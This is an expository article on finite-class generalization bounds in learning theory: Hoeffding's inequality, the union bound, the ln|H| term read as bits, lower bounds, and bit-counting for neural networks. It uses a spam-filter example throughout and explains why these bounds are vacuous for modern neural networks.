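# Finite-Class Generalization Bounds and Why They Are Far Looser Than Measured Test Accuracy

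## What a generalization bound promises

In machine learning, a generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. A learning procedure looks for a model that does well on examples with known answers, but that model may still do badly on other examples. The simplest generalization bound, the finite-class bound, depends on the number of examples and the logarithm of the number of models the procedure could choose from. It dates from the early 1960s, and students of learning theory still learn it in their first weeks.

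### The setting

Suppose an office administrator wants a spam filter and writes down 1,000 candidate rules. Each rule marks an email as spam if it contains a certain word, such as "prize", and lets it through otherwise. She then labels 200 past emails by hand and keeps the rule that gets the fewest wrong.

Each rule is a *hypothesis*, meaning one fixed way of turning an input into a label. A neural network with its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) all set is also one hypothesis, and a different setting of the weights is another. The list of 1,000 rules is the *hypothesis class*, written H, and its size |H| is 1,000. The administrator has to fix H before she looks at the data. Otherwise she could add a rule that marks as spam exactly the spam messages among her 200 emails, which would make no mistakes on those emails and catch no new spam. Such rules always exist. *Benign Interpolation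 and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that any number of classifiers fit a given set of data perfectly and behave differently everywhere else. A learner therefore has to restrict the choice somehow.

The theory uses *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. All mistakes count equally, whether the rule sends a job offer to the spam folder or leaves an advertisement in the inbox. The *training error* is the average loss over the n = 200 labelled training emails, which is the share that the rule gets wrong. If the chosen rule gets 12 wrong, its training error is 6%.

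The administrator cares about email that has not arrived yet. To connect it with the email she has, the theory assumes that every message, past or future, is drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. The *true error* of a rule h is P[h(x) ≠ y], the probability that h mislabels a new message x from that distribution, where y is the correct label. Suppose this is 9%. The *generalization gap* is the true error minus the training error, here 3 percentage points.

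She cannot compute the true error, but she can estimate it by labelling another 1,000 emails that played no part in her choice and counting the rule's mistakes on them. If the rule gets 88 wrong, its *test error* is 8.8%. An estimate from 1,000 emails is usually within two percentage points of the true error.

The assumption of a single distribution is strong. Spammers change their wording, so a guarantee about this year's distribution does not carry over to next year's. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but add that the puzzle about neural networks does not depend on it.

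### Why the chosen rule needs special treatment

If the administrator had only one rule in mind from the start, her 200 emails would measure its error as well as a test set would. The problem arises when she uses the emails to choose among rules. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. Any poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, so with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit it and be picked.

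Suppose 1,000 spam-detection rules, each no better than a coin toss and independent of the others, are tested on ten emails. A given rule gets all ten right with probability 1 in 1,024, so the chance that at least one rule does is about 62%. A perfect record on ten emails would be decent evidence for a rule chosen before the test, but it is close to no evidence for a rule chosen because it scored best.

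The usual remedy is to prove that the training errors of all the rules in H are simultaneously close to their true errors, a property called *uniform convergence*. The training error is then close to the true error for whichever rule the administrator picks, regardless of how they pick it. Similar rules tend to get the same emails right by luck, so the number of rules can overstate the risk that one of them has a misleading training error. Seldin mentions this in passing, but it causes much of the later trouble with the bound.

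### Probability 1−δ, and every distribution

The finite-class bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, every hypothesis in H has a true error no greater than its training error plus an allowance. The allowance shrinks as n grows and rises slowly with |H|.

The probability in that statement refers to the draw of the training set. The administrator might, by bad luck, have pulled 200 emails that look nothing like her usual mail. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, notes that an extremely unlikely training set could always turn up and make everything behave nonsensically, so no guarantee can cover every possible draw. If δ is 0.05 and she repeated the whole exercise many times, each with 200 fresh emails, the bound would fail in at most one in twenty repetitions. Once she has her emails and her rule, the true error is a fixed number that is either below the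 bound or not, so 1−δ is not the probability that this particular rule is good.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) uses an urn to illustrate the difference between this kind of failure and ordinary error. The urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone draws a sample to learn which types it contains. The sample will probably miss very rare types, so a sensible aim is to see the types that make up all but 1% of the marbles. An unlucky draw can miss even that target, so a sensible guarantee is to succeed with 99% probability. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough when the allowed fraction of unseen marbles and the allowed probability of failure are both 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions in the urn.

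Such bounds are attractive because the user need not know or assume anything about the distribution except that it stays the same throughout. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues work through a rule for recognizing men of "medium build", defined as a range of heights combined with a range of weights. By their formula, about 480 labelled examples are enough to get the error below 5% with 99% confidence. The number is the same for jockeys as for rugby players, provided that the examples come from the population where the rule will be used.

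A guarantee that holds for every distribution is demanding because it must cover the worst one, even if the real one is easy. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) gave a sufficient condition for uniform convergence that does not depend on the distribution, and a necessary and sufficient condition that does. A class can therefore fail the distribution-free condition and still show uniform convergence under the distribution that produced the data.

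A bound can also be true but *vacuous*, meaning that it is no better than what anyone knew without data, such as that the error rate is at most 100%. With few examples or an enormous class, the allowance alone exceeds 100%. Sutherland's example is a theorem that puts the excess error below four when errors cannot exceed one. Such a result is not evidence against the model, which may still be excellent.

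### Three questions about a learned rule

Suppose the best of the administrator's 1,000 rules has a true error of 7%. However much labelled email she collects, she can't get below 7% without writing a better list. Theorists call this 7% the *approximation error*.

The rule she chose has a true error of 9%, two percentage points higher than that of the best rule she could have chosen. This gap, which comes from choosing based on limited data, is the *estimation error*.

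Her training error was 6%, but her error on new data will be 9%. The 3-point difference is the generalization gap, which the bound limits directly.

The bound does not cover approximation error. A list of 1,000 useless rules can have very small gaps, with training and true errors both near 50%. The bound limits estimation error indirectly, through an argument that Sutherland sets out. The administrator kept the rule with the fewest training mistakes, so the chosen rule made no more of them than the best rule did. Suppose that the chosen rule's true error is at most five points above its training error, and that the best rule's training error is at most five points above its true error. Then the chosen rule's true error is at most ten points above the best rule's. The condition on the best rule is easy to meet, because which rule is best does not depend on the sample, and so an ordinary law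 of averages applies to it.

A longer list may contain a better rule, which lowers the approximation error, but it also makes it more likely that some rule does well on the sample by luck, which raises the allowance in the bound. Sterkenburg and colleagues read the classical theory as support for a version of Occam's razor, in which a learner who wants a guarantee of a small gap should choose from a simple class. Simplicity here is a property of the whole class, not of the rule chosen from it.

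### Where the bound came from

One ingredient is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began working together at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow in 1962, developed the other, a term that grows with the size of the class. Chervonenkis (2015) recalls in *Chervonenkis's Recollections* that they started with a problem that involved no probability, in which a teacher labels objects by one of N known rules and the learner strikes out every rule that disagrees. They hoped that about log N well-chosen examples would leave only the teacher's rule, much as a few weighings find a counterfeit coin, but they found that some lists of rules require N−1 examples.

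In March 1963 they changed the problem so that the examples came at random from an unknown distribution and the learner only had to find a rule that was nearly right. A rule with true error above κ makes no mistakes on l examples with probability at most (1−κ)^l. In a list of N rules, the probability that any such rule makes no mistakes is therefore at most N(1−κ)^l. Roughly (ln N + ln(1/η))/κ examples are enough to keep this probability below a small number η. For 1,000 rules, an error of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, that is about 230 examples. The result covered only learners that make no mistakes on the training examples.

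Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, call the presence of the factor N in the bound a real breakthrough. They report that distinguished colleagues thought it unnecessary, reasoning that a probability estimate that holds for any given rule must also hold for the one the algorithm picks. Yakov Khurgin, a professor in Moscow, made this argument in the summer of 1965. Chervonenkis replied that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow is tiny, but much greater in a venereal clinic, and that looking for the best rule is like a trip to the clinic. He was right, because the algorithm picks a rule for doing well on the sample, which makes it more likely that the rule's measured error is too low. Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended their results to infinite classes in 1966 and published them in 1968 and 1971. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces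 the true beginnings of statistical learning theory to the three-page announcement of 1968.

Valiant came to the subject from computer science and required the learner to finish in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had not. Three years later, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for learning in Valiant's sense. Their 1989 paper then combined Valiant's model with Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory.

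Modern neural networks come from classes so large that the classical bounds become vacuous, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe. Yet these networks make few mistakes on new examples, often after fitting their training data perfectly.

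## From Hoeffding's inequality to a bound for the whole class

The proof of the finite-class bound first uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that any one fixed hypothesis rarely has a sample error far from its true error. The union bound then extends this to every hypothesis in the class by adding the probabilities of a large gap. Each step somewhat overstates the probability of such a gap, and for neural networks the overstatement becomes enormous.

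### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose the office administrator had only one rule in mind before labelling any email, which marks a message as spam if it contains "prize". Each of the n emails scores 1 if the rule gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. These scores are independent, each has expected value p, the rule's true error, and their average is the training error p̂. The danger is that p̂ comes out much lower than p, which would make a bad rule look good.

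Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, limited the chance of this for any independent quantities with known lower and upper limits. For quantities between 0 and 1, the inequality is

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

With 200 emails, the rule has at most an e^(−4), or 1.8%, chance of looking at least ten percentage points better than it is. With 400 emails, the chance is at most e^(−8), or 0.03%. The same bound applies to the chance that p̂ is too high by at least ε.

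The proof starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it is at least t is at most its expected value divided by t, for any positive t. For example, at most a tenth of households can have at least ten times the average income. The inequality gives a weak bound on its own. Seldin applies it to the probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin and gets a bound of 5/8, or 62.5%, while the true probability is about 5.5%.

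Markov's inequality becomes much stronger when applied to an exponential. For each example, take p minus the recorded 0 or 1, and let S be the sum of these n differences. S has an expected value of zero, and p − p̂ ≥ ε exactly when S ≥ nε. For any positive number λ, this is also the same event as e^(λS) ≥ e^(λnε), so Markov's inequality gives

P(S ≥ nε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λS)],

where E stands for the expected value.

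The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each example. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Seldin stresses that the proof fails without independence, and that the average of dependent quantities may never approach its expected value. If all 200 emails were copies of one message, for instance, the training error would be either 0% or 100%.

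Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor, and Sutherland (2025) gives a short proof in *Concentration Inequalities*. Let Z be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let ψ(λ) = ln E[e^(λZ)] = ln(1 − p + p·e^λ). Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = p. The second derivative is ψ′(1 − ψ′), which is at most 1/4 because x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2. By Taylor's theorem, ψ(λ) is at most λp + λ²/8 for every real λ. Subtracting the mean from Z removes the λp term, so each factor is at most e^(λ²/8).

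The 1/4 is the variance of a fair coin toss, the largest that a 0–1 quantity can have. A rule with a true error of 2% has a much smaller variance, and tighter inequalities use this.

Multiplying the n factors together gives

P(S ≥ nε) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − λnε).

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the λ that minimizes the exponent. The minimum is at λ = 4ε, where the exponent is 2nε² − 4nε² = −2nε², as in Hoeffding's inequality. This choice does not depend on the data, so λ can be fixed before seeing the sample.

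For the ten coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 17%. Chebyshev's inequality, an older result that uses only the variance, gives 28%. The gap grows quickly for rarer events. Sutherland compares the two methods by finding the distance from its mean that a normally distributed average has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding. The exact distance is 4.4 standard deviations, while the exponential method gives 4.9 and Chebyshev's inequality gives 316. The bound for a whole class depends on events about this rare.

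Hoeffding's inequalities stood unimproved until 1995, according to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

### The error bar on a test set

Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin for a single hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases it to only 1.9 points, but halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

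This margin is also the error bar on a test set. Once training is over, a neural network is one fixed hypothesis, so the formula applies to it however many weights it has, provided the test examples played no part in training or selection. A network that gets 3% of 10,000 test images wrong has a true error of at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding proved that the inequality also holds for a random sample taken without replacement from a finite collection, such as an archive of photographs, so the images need not be fully independent draws.

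A model's test score is a biased estimate if it was also used to choose that model. In one of Seldin's examples, someone tests a classifier, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead and keeps it because it scores better on the same test set.

The 1.2-point margin is *one-sided*, meaning it limits only how far the true error can lie above the measured error. Some theorems use a *two-sided* margin, which limits the distance in both directions. The chance of a deviation of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²), so ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) and the margin grows to 1.4 points. The margins below are one-sided unless stated otherwise, because an upper limit on the true error needs only that form.

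### Why a chosen rule falls outside the inequality

The same formula can't be applied directly to the rule that scored best out of 1,000. Which rule scores best depends on all the emails together, so the chosen rule's result on one email is no longer independent of its result on another. Sutherland points out that the proof then fails at the step where the expected value of the product is split into separate factors.

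The training error of the selected rule is also biased. Seldin explains that if a rule is fixed in advance, exchanging a training email for a new one doesn't change the rule, so its training error equals its true error on average. But when the administrator selects the rule with the lowest training error, the same exchange may change which rule she selects. The selected rule suits the emails she happened to draw and will most likely do worse on others.

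The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the problem with a picture. A large circle contains every training set the learner might draw. Inside it, each bad rule has a small oval containing the samples that make that rule look good. The ovals differ because different samples favor different rules. The "prize" rule looks good on samples with unusually few honest emails about prizes, while a rule based on the word "invoice" looks good on samples with few genuine invoices. Few samples are misleading for any one rule, but a learner that picks the best-looking rule can go wrong if its sample lies in any of the ovals.

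Khurgin's 1965 argument went wrong here, and people still misread the single-hypothesis inequality in the same way. For each rule, there is a 95% chance that the training error understates the true error by no more than the margin, but the chance that this holds for all the rules at once can be below 95%.

### Dividing up the risk of failure

The *union bound* solves this problem. It is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances, however the events are related. In the picture, the ovals together cover at most the sum of their separate areas, and less than that if they overlap.

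If the administrator accepts a total risk of δ, she can therefore allow each of the |H| rules a risk of δ/|H|. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, that is a risk of 0.00005 per rule, or 1 in 20,000. The risks don't have to be equal, but equal risks are the natural choice when she has no reason to favour any rule.

Replacing δ with δ/|H| in the single-hypothesis margin turns ln(1/δ) into ln(|H|/δ), which is ln|H| + ln(1/δ). This gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

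true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is one-sided uniform convergence. It limits how far true error can exceed training error for every rule in the class at once, so the guarantee holds however the administrator chose her rule. Covering every possible choice loosens the bound through the ln|H| term, which reflects how much information it takes to pick out one hypothesis from the class.

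For her 1,000 rules and 200 emails, the margin is 15.7 percentage points. The chosen rule had a training error of 6%, so she can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 21.7%. Its true error was 9%, so even in this small example the margin is about five times the actual gap of 3 points.

The bound becomes useful with more data. The table gives the margins for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, along with those the same argument would give using Chebyshev's inequality.

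| Hypotheses in the class | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Margin from Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 71 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 points | 2,236 points |

Chebyshev's inequality, combined with a union bound over the class H, gives a margin of √(|H|/(4nδ)). This margin grows with the square root of the class size, so it is tolerable for one hypothesis but too wide to be useful for a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality replaces |H| with its logarithm, because its bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially as the margin widens.

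### How many examples the bound requires

Solving for n instead gives the number of examples needed for a margin of ε:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

Goel (2025) works this out in the lecture notes *Generalization Bound* for a spam filter that looks for one of 5,000 keywords. About 2,440 labelled emails are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every rule's training error is within five percentage points of its true error. If the rules look for pairs of keywords instead, the class grows 2,500-fold to about 12.5 million rules, but the number of emails needed rises only to about 4,000.

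The required number of examples thus grows with the logarithm of the class size, so the size of the class that the examples can support grows exponentially with their number. With 10,000 examples, a five-point margin and δ = 0.05, the class can contain about 2.6 × 10^20 hypotheses. A smaller margin raises the required number of examples much more than a larger class does. Reducing the margin in Goel's keyword example from five points to one would take 25 times as many emails, or about 61,000.

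Taking the logarithm of the class size does not keep the bound small if the class is exponentially large in n. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day. The college has 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws, possibly with repeats. H contains every way of assigning "even" or "odd" to the 2n ID numbers, which makes 2^(2n) hypotheses. At least one of them fits the sample perfectly, but the learner can only guess for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the college. The expected true error is therefore at least 25%, and about 30% for a large college.

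The finite-class margin in this example is more than √(ln 2), or 83 percentage points, for every n. No bound that holds for every hypothesis in this class could give a small margin, because some hypotheses fit the sample perfectly and fail elsewhere. Still, 83% is well above the error that the learner should expect.

### Comparison with the best hypothesis in the class

The earlier argument about estimation error also bounds how much worse the administrator's rule is than the best one on the list. If every rule's training error is within ε of its true error, the rule with the fewest training mistakes has a true error at most 2ε higher than the best rule's.

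This factor of 2 quadruples the number of examples required, because getting within ε of the best hypothesis requires a margin of ε/2 for each hypothesis. In the single-keyword example, guaranteeing that the chosen keyword is within five points of the best one would take about 9,800 emails.

The full factor of 2 is convenient but not necessary. Sutherland divides δ into |H| + 1 equal shares, one for each hypothesis looking too good and one for the best hypothesis looking too bad. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this puts the chosen hypothesis within 4.5 percentage points of the best. But the last share can be larger, because it covers only one hypothesis, fixed in advance. If it gets half of δ and the other shares split the rest equally, the margins are 1.4 and 2.3 points, for a total of 3.7.

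### A faster bound for zero training error

Chervonenkis's result of March 1963 applied only to hypotheses that make no training mistakes, and for these it is much stronger than the general bound. In the present notation, it limits the chance that any hypothesis with a true error above ε makes no mistakes to |H|(1 − ε)^n, which is at most |H|e^(−nε). Setting this last expression equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H with zero training error satisfies

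true error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

For a million hypotheses, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.17%, compared with 2.9% from the general bound. The formula has no square root, so ten times as many examples make the limit ten times smaller, while the general margin shrinks only by a factor of about three.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains why the rates differ. The general bound requires estimating the error of every hypothesis. The zero-error bound only requires ruling out that a bad hypothesis makes no mistakes by luck, which is much rarer. On a sample of 1,000 examples, a hypothesis with a true error of 1% makes ten mistakes on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 23,000. Hoeffding's inequality can only limit the chance of a training error this far below the true error, one percentage point, to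 82%.

With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, zero training error on about 1,700 examples guarantees a true error of at most 1%. The general bound needs about 84,000 examples to guarantee that the true error is at most one percentage point above the training error. The Indian Institute of Science lecture notes *PAC Learning* describe the general case as needing a quadratically larger sample.

Textbooks usually state the zero-error bound under the assumption of *realizability*, meaning that some hypothesis in H has zero true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it this way, as does Zhao. The assumption ensures that the learner can always find a hypothesis with no training errors, but the argument above doesn't use it. If a learner finds a hypothesis with no training errors, the bound holds even when some labels are wrong and no hypothesis in H is perfect. This matters for neural networks,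 which often fit their training data perfectly even when it contains wrong labels.

The general bound is also much too loose when mistakes are rare. Suppose a hypothesis from the class of a million makes one mistake on 10,000 examples. The zero-error bound no longer applies, and the limit rises from 0.17% to 2.9% under the general bound. This increase is far larger than one mistake justifies, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variance of a fair coin toss whatever the true error rate. An exact calculation of the chance of making at most one mistake, with the same failure budget for each hypothesis, gives a limit of about 0.20%.

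## What the logarithm of the class size charges for

Both the general bound and the zero-error bound depend on the size of the class through ln|H|. Seldin attributes this term to considering many hypotheses instead of one. It is easiest to understand in bits, as the length of the shortest label that can tell every hypothesis in the class apart. For some classes, chance misleads the learner by almost as much as the term allows, so no proof that covers every class can omit it.

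### Naming one hypothesis

Suppose the administrator wants to tell a colleague who has the same numbered list which of her 1,000 spam rules she chose. Ten binary digits are enough, because they give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. In general, log₂|H| bits, rounded up, are enough to identify any member of H. The bound uses the natural logarithm, whose unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Specifying one of her 1,000 rules takes ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

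The logarithm of the class size depends only on how many hypotheses the learner can choose from, not on how complex each one is. For a class of two enormous neural networks, both fixed before anyone sees the data, it is one bit.

Doubling the class adds one bit to the logarithm of its size, whether the class grows from 1,000 rules to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Because the bound adds ln|H| to ln(1/δ), this widens the margin as much as halving δ, the accepted risk of failure. To keep the margin at ε, the learner needs about 0.35/ε² more examples for each doubling, which is about 140 for a five-point margin and 3,500 for a one-point margin.

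Each label is also one bit, so the length of a rule's name can be compared directly with n. By the union bound, the chance that at least one rule in a class with k-bit names matches n coin-toss labels is at most 2^k · 2^(−n), or 2^(k−n). For 10-bit names and 30 emails, this bound is about one in a million, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence of a real pattern. For 30-bit names, a perfect fit could easily be luck. A hypothesis with a description much shorter than n bits is unlikely to encode n random labels, which Zhao calls an Occam principle.

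### Luck among coin-flipping classifiers

If the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers have 1,000 training examples instead of ten, a typical one gets about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, but the best gets about 551. Its training accuracy of 55.1% is 5.1 points above its true accuracy of 50%, purely by luck. A single coin-tossing classifier, picked in advance, would do this well only about once in 1,400 attempts.

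The log-cardinality term alone, √(ln|H|/(2n)), gives a margin of 5.9 points here, so the gain from luck is 87% of that margin. Including the ln(1/δ) term raises the margin to 7.0 points at 95% confidence. With a million such classifiers, the best scores about 57.7%, and the log-cardinality term gives 8.3 points.

The two figures get closer still as the numbers of examples and classifiers grow. Orabona and Pal (2015) explain this using random walks in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*. A walk moves up or down one step at each coin toss, just as a classifier's lead of right answers over wrong ones does. The highest endpoint of d independent walks of n steps is, on average, at most √(2n ln d), and the ratio of that average to the bound tends to 1 as first n and then d increase. Dividing the lead by 2n gives the excess accuracy, so the bound becomes √(ln d/(2n)),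 which is the log-cardinality term.

Orabona and Pal use this result for a problem with no assumption about where the data come from. In each of n rounds, a forecaster follows one of d experts, and its *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best expert. Known algorithms keep the expected regret to at most √((n/2) ln d) for any sequence of outcomes, which is n times the log-cardinality term. For 1,000 experts and 1,000 rounds, that is 59 mistakes. If each expert is right or wrong by coin toss, every forecaster makes 500 mistakes on average while the best expert makes about 449, so a regret of about 51 is unavoidable. The extra error from choosing among many candidates is therefore not just a product of the union bound.

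### A cost no learner can avoid

The lucky score in the coin-flip example is misleading but harmless, since every classifier is equally bad. A lucky score does harm only if it leads the learner to reject a better hypothesis.

Audibert (2009), in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, proved that this loss is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the inputs are V distinct points and H contains every way of labelling them, so that log₂|H| = V. For any learner, and n at least V, some distribution makes its expected true error exceed that of the best hypothesis by at least

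(1/8)·√(log₂|H|/n).

The constant improves on some earlier bounds by a factor of more than 1,000.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose all email comes from ten senders in equal amounts, and a rule labels each sender as spam or not, which gives 1,024 possible rules. For each sender, the share of spam is either 52.5% or 47.5%, and the learner has 1,000 emails, about 100 from each. The number of spam messages in 100 has a standard deviation of five, so an imbalance of 2.5 is hard to detect, and the majority label in the sample is wrong for about 31% of senders. Each wrong label raises the error on that sender's email by five points, so the average loss is about 1.5 points. Audibert's formula guarantees a loss of at least 1.25 points.

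A slightly larger imbalance makes wrong labels rarer but increases the loss from each one. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, found that the constant rises from 0.125 to about 0.17 when there are many examples per point, which gives a loss of 1.7 percentage points here. The log-cardinality term has the right form for this class, but at 5.9 percentage points it is about three times as large as the unavoidable loss.

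When a learner minimizes training error, its average generalization gap is at least as large as the average amount by which its test error exceeds that of the best hypothesis. This is because its training error is never higher than the best hypothesis's training error, which on average equals that hypothesis's test error. Such a learner therefore cannot avoid a gap of order √(ln|H|/n) in this class.

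Other classes of the same size may have much smaller gaps, for example if their rules are nearly identical. The labels in the example are also almost coin tosses. If the best rule erred on only 2% of emails, Audibert's guaranteed minimum for ten senders and 1,000 emails would fall from 1.25 points to 0.24.

Without label noise, the minimum is 0.17 points, and the loss comes from rare inputs instead. Suppose one sender writes almost all the email and each of the other nine sends one message in 1,001. Each rare sender has about a 37% chance of being missing from the sample, in which case the learner has to guess. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

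Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner that matches the lower bounds up to a constant, whatever the error L* of the best hypothesis. In the sender example, its excess error is of order

√(L*(V + ln(1/δ))/n) + (V + ln(1/δ))/n.

The theorem establishes how the loss scales, but its constant is 200 million, so it gives no useful limit for ordinary sample sizes. The scaling still matters for neural networks because, when some network in the class makes very few mistakes, the worst-case loss no longer has to be of order √(ln|H|/n).

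The worst-case distribution also changes with n, because the imbalance has to shrink as the data grow. If the shares stay at 52.5% and 47.5%, the majority label for a sender is wrong in only about one in 3.5 million samples of 100,000 emails. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves that for any fixed distribution, the excess error on a finite class can fall exponentially with n. The lower bound therefore limits the guarantees possible without knowing the distribution, and a learner may do far better on a particular problem.

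### A budget in bits

Solving the bound for the class size shows how much choice a training set can support. For a margin of ε, the class can have at most

(2nε² − ln(1/δ))/0.693 bits.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a margin of 10 percentage points allows about 1,440 bits for specifying a hypothesis, which is 180 bytes, or one long sentence of plain text. A margin of one percentage point allows only about 10 bits, or a class of about 1,100 hypotheses.

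The margin stays below 100 points only up to about 144,000 bits (18 kB, or roughly ten pages of text). Beyond that, the general bound is vacuous even for a hypothesis with no training errors. In a problem with two equally common labels, a coin toss achieves 50% accuracy, and guaranteeing anything better requires a margin below 50 points, which allows only 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kB.

The zero-error bound allows a larger class at small margins. For a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the 50,000 examples, it guarantees a true error of at most 10% if the logarithm of the class size is at most about 7,200 bits, five times what the general bound allows. Under both bounds, the number of bits allowed grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, similarly writes that a rule's true error is close to its training error when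 the number of bits needed to write the rule is small compared with the sample size.

### Counting models by stored precision

A more flexible spam filter might give each of 1,000 words a weight and mark an email as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. If the weights can be any real numbers, H is infinite and the finite-class bound does not apply. But a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the program has only finitely many settings.

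McAllester counts them directly. With d parameters of b bits each, there are 2^(bd) settings, and so at most that many hypotheses. This gives

ln|H| ≤ 0.693·bd.

The filter with 1,000 weights of 32 bits has 32,000 bits, or about 22,000 nats. Guaranteeing a five-point margin with 95% confidence would take about 4.4 million labelled emails.

The required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Each 32-bit parameter requires about 1,100 more examples for a 10-point margin, or 11 more to keep the margin below 100 points. With three or more bits per parameter, the general bound is vacuous for any model that has at least as many parameters as training examples. The table shows the largest models that 50,000 examples can support at δ = 0.05.

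| Bits per parameter | Most parameters for a 10-point margin | Most parameters for a margin below 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 44 | 4,508 |
| 16 | 89 | 9,016 |
| 8 | 179 | 18,033 |
| 1 | 1,438 | 144,265 |

Modern neural networks, which often have millions of weights or more, are far outside these limits.

Restricting the class tightens the bound if the learner chooses the restriction before seeing the data. McAllester considers models in which at most s of the d parameters are nonzero. Each nonzero parameter adds ln d nats to the logarithm of the class size for its position and 0.693·b nats for its b-bit value. For a million 32-bit parameters with at most 1,000 nonzero, the total is about 36,000 nats, compared with 22 million for the unrestricted class.

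### What the count leaves out

The number of possible weight settings depends only on the number of stored bits. Two network designs with equally large weight files get the same bound, even if one can represent far more varied rules than the other. Many settings may produce the same predictions, and training may never reach most of the others.

Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit weights doubles ln|H| and widens the margin by about 41%, although it barely changes what the model can do in practice. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) notes that limited precision is enough to describe a network in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect how well it fits. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (2024) also uses the finiteness of digital computing, but derives bounds that stay robust as machine precision increases.

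Still, counting parameters without their precision would be worse. Zhao's example is a classifier with one adjustable parameter a, which labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). If a can be any real number, the wave can oscillate fast enough to fit any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points. If a has only 32 bits, there are at most 2^32 classifiers, so they cannot produce every labelling of more than 32 points. The bit count captures this limit, but the parameter count does not, because it is one in both cases.

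### Covering a continuous class with a grid

Alternatively, the proof can use a finite grid of hypotheses chosen regardless of the computer's precision. Audibert points out that such finite sets, called covering nets, can generally replace a continuous class. The learner can still return any real-valued setting, as long as some member of the grid behaves almost identically.

Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 201 values per weight, so each weight adds 5.3 nats to the logarithm of the class size, instead of the 22.2 nats for 32 stored bits. Rounding to the grid moves each weight by at most 0.005. If rounding changes the loss on every example by at most η, the training error and the true error each change by at most η. The finite-class bound for the grid then covers every real-valued setting of the weights, with 2η added to the margin.

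A finer grid makes η smaller, and making the steps ten times as small adds only 2.3 nats per weight to the logarithm of the class size. This argument doesn't apply directly to the 0–1 loss, because a tiny change in a weight can flip the predicted label of an email close to the boundary. Proofs therefore often use a loss that changes gradually.

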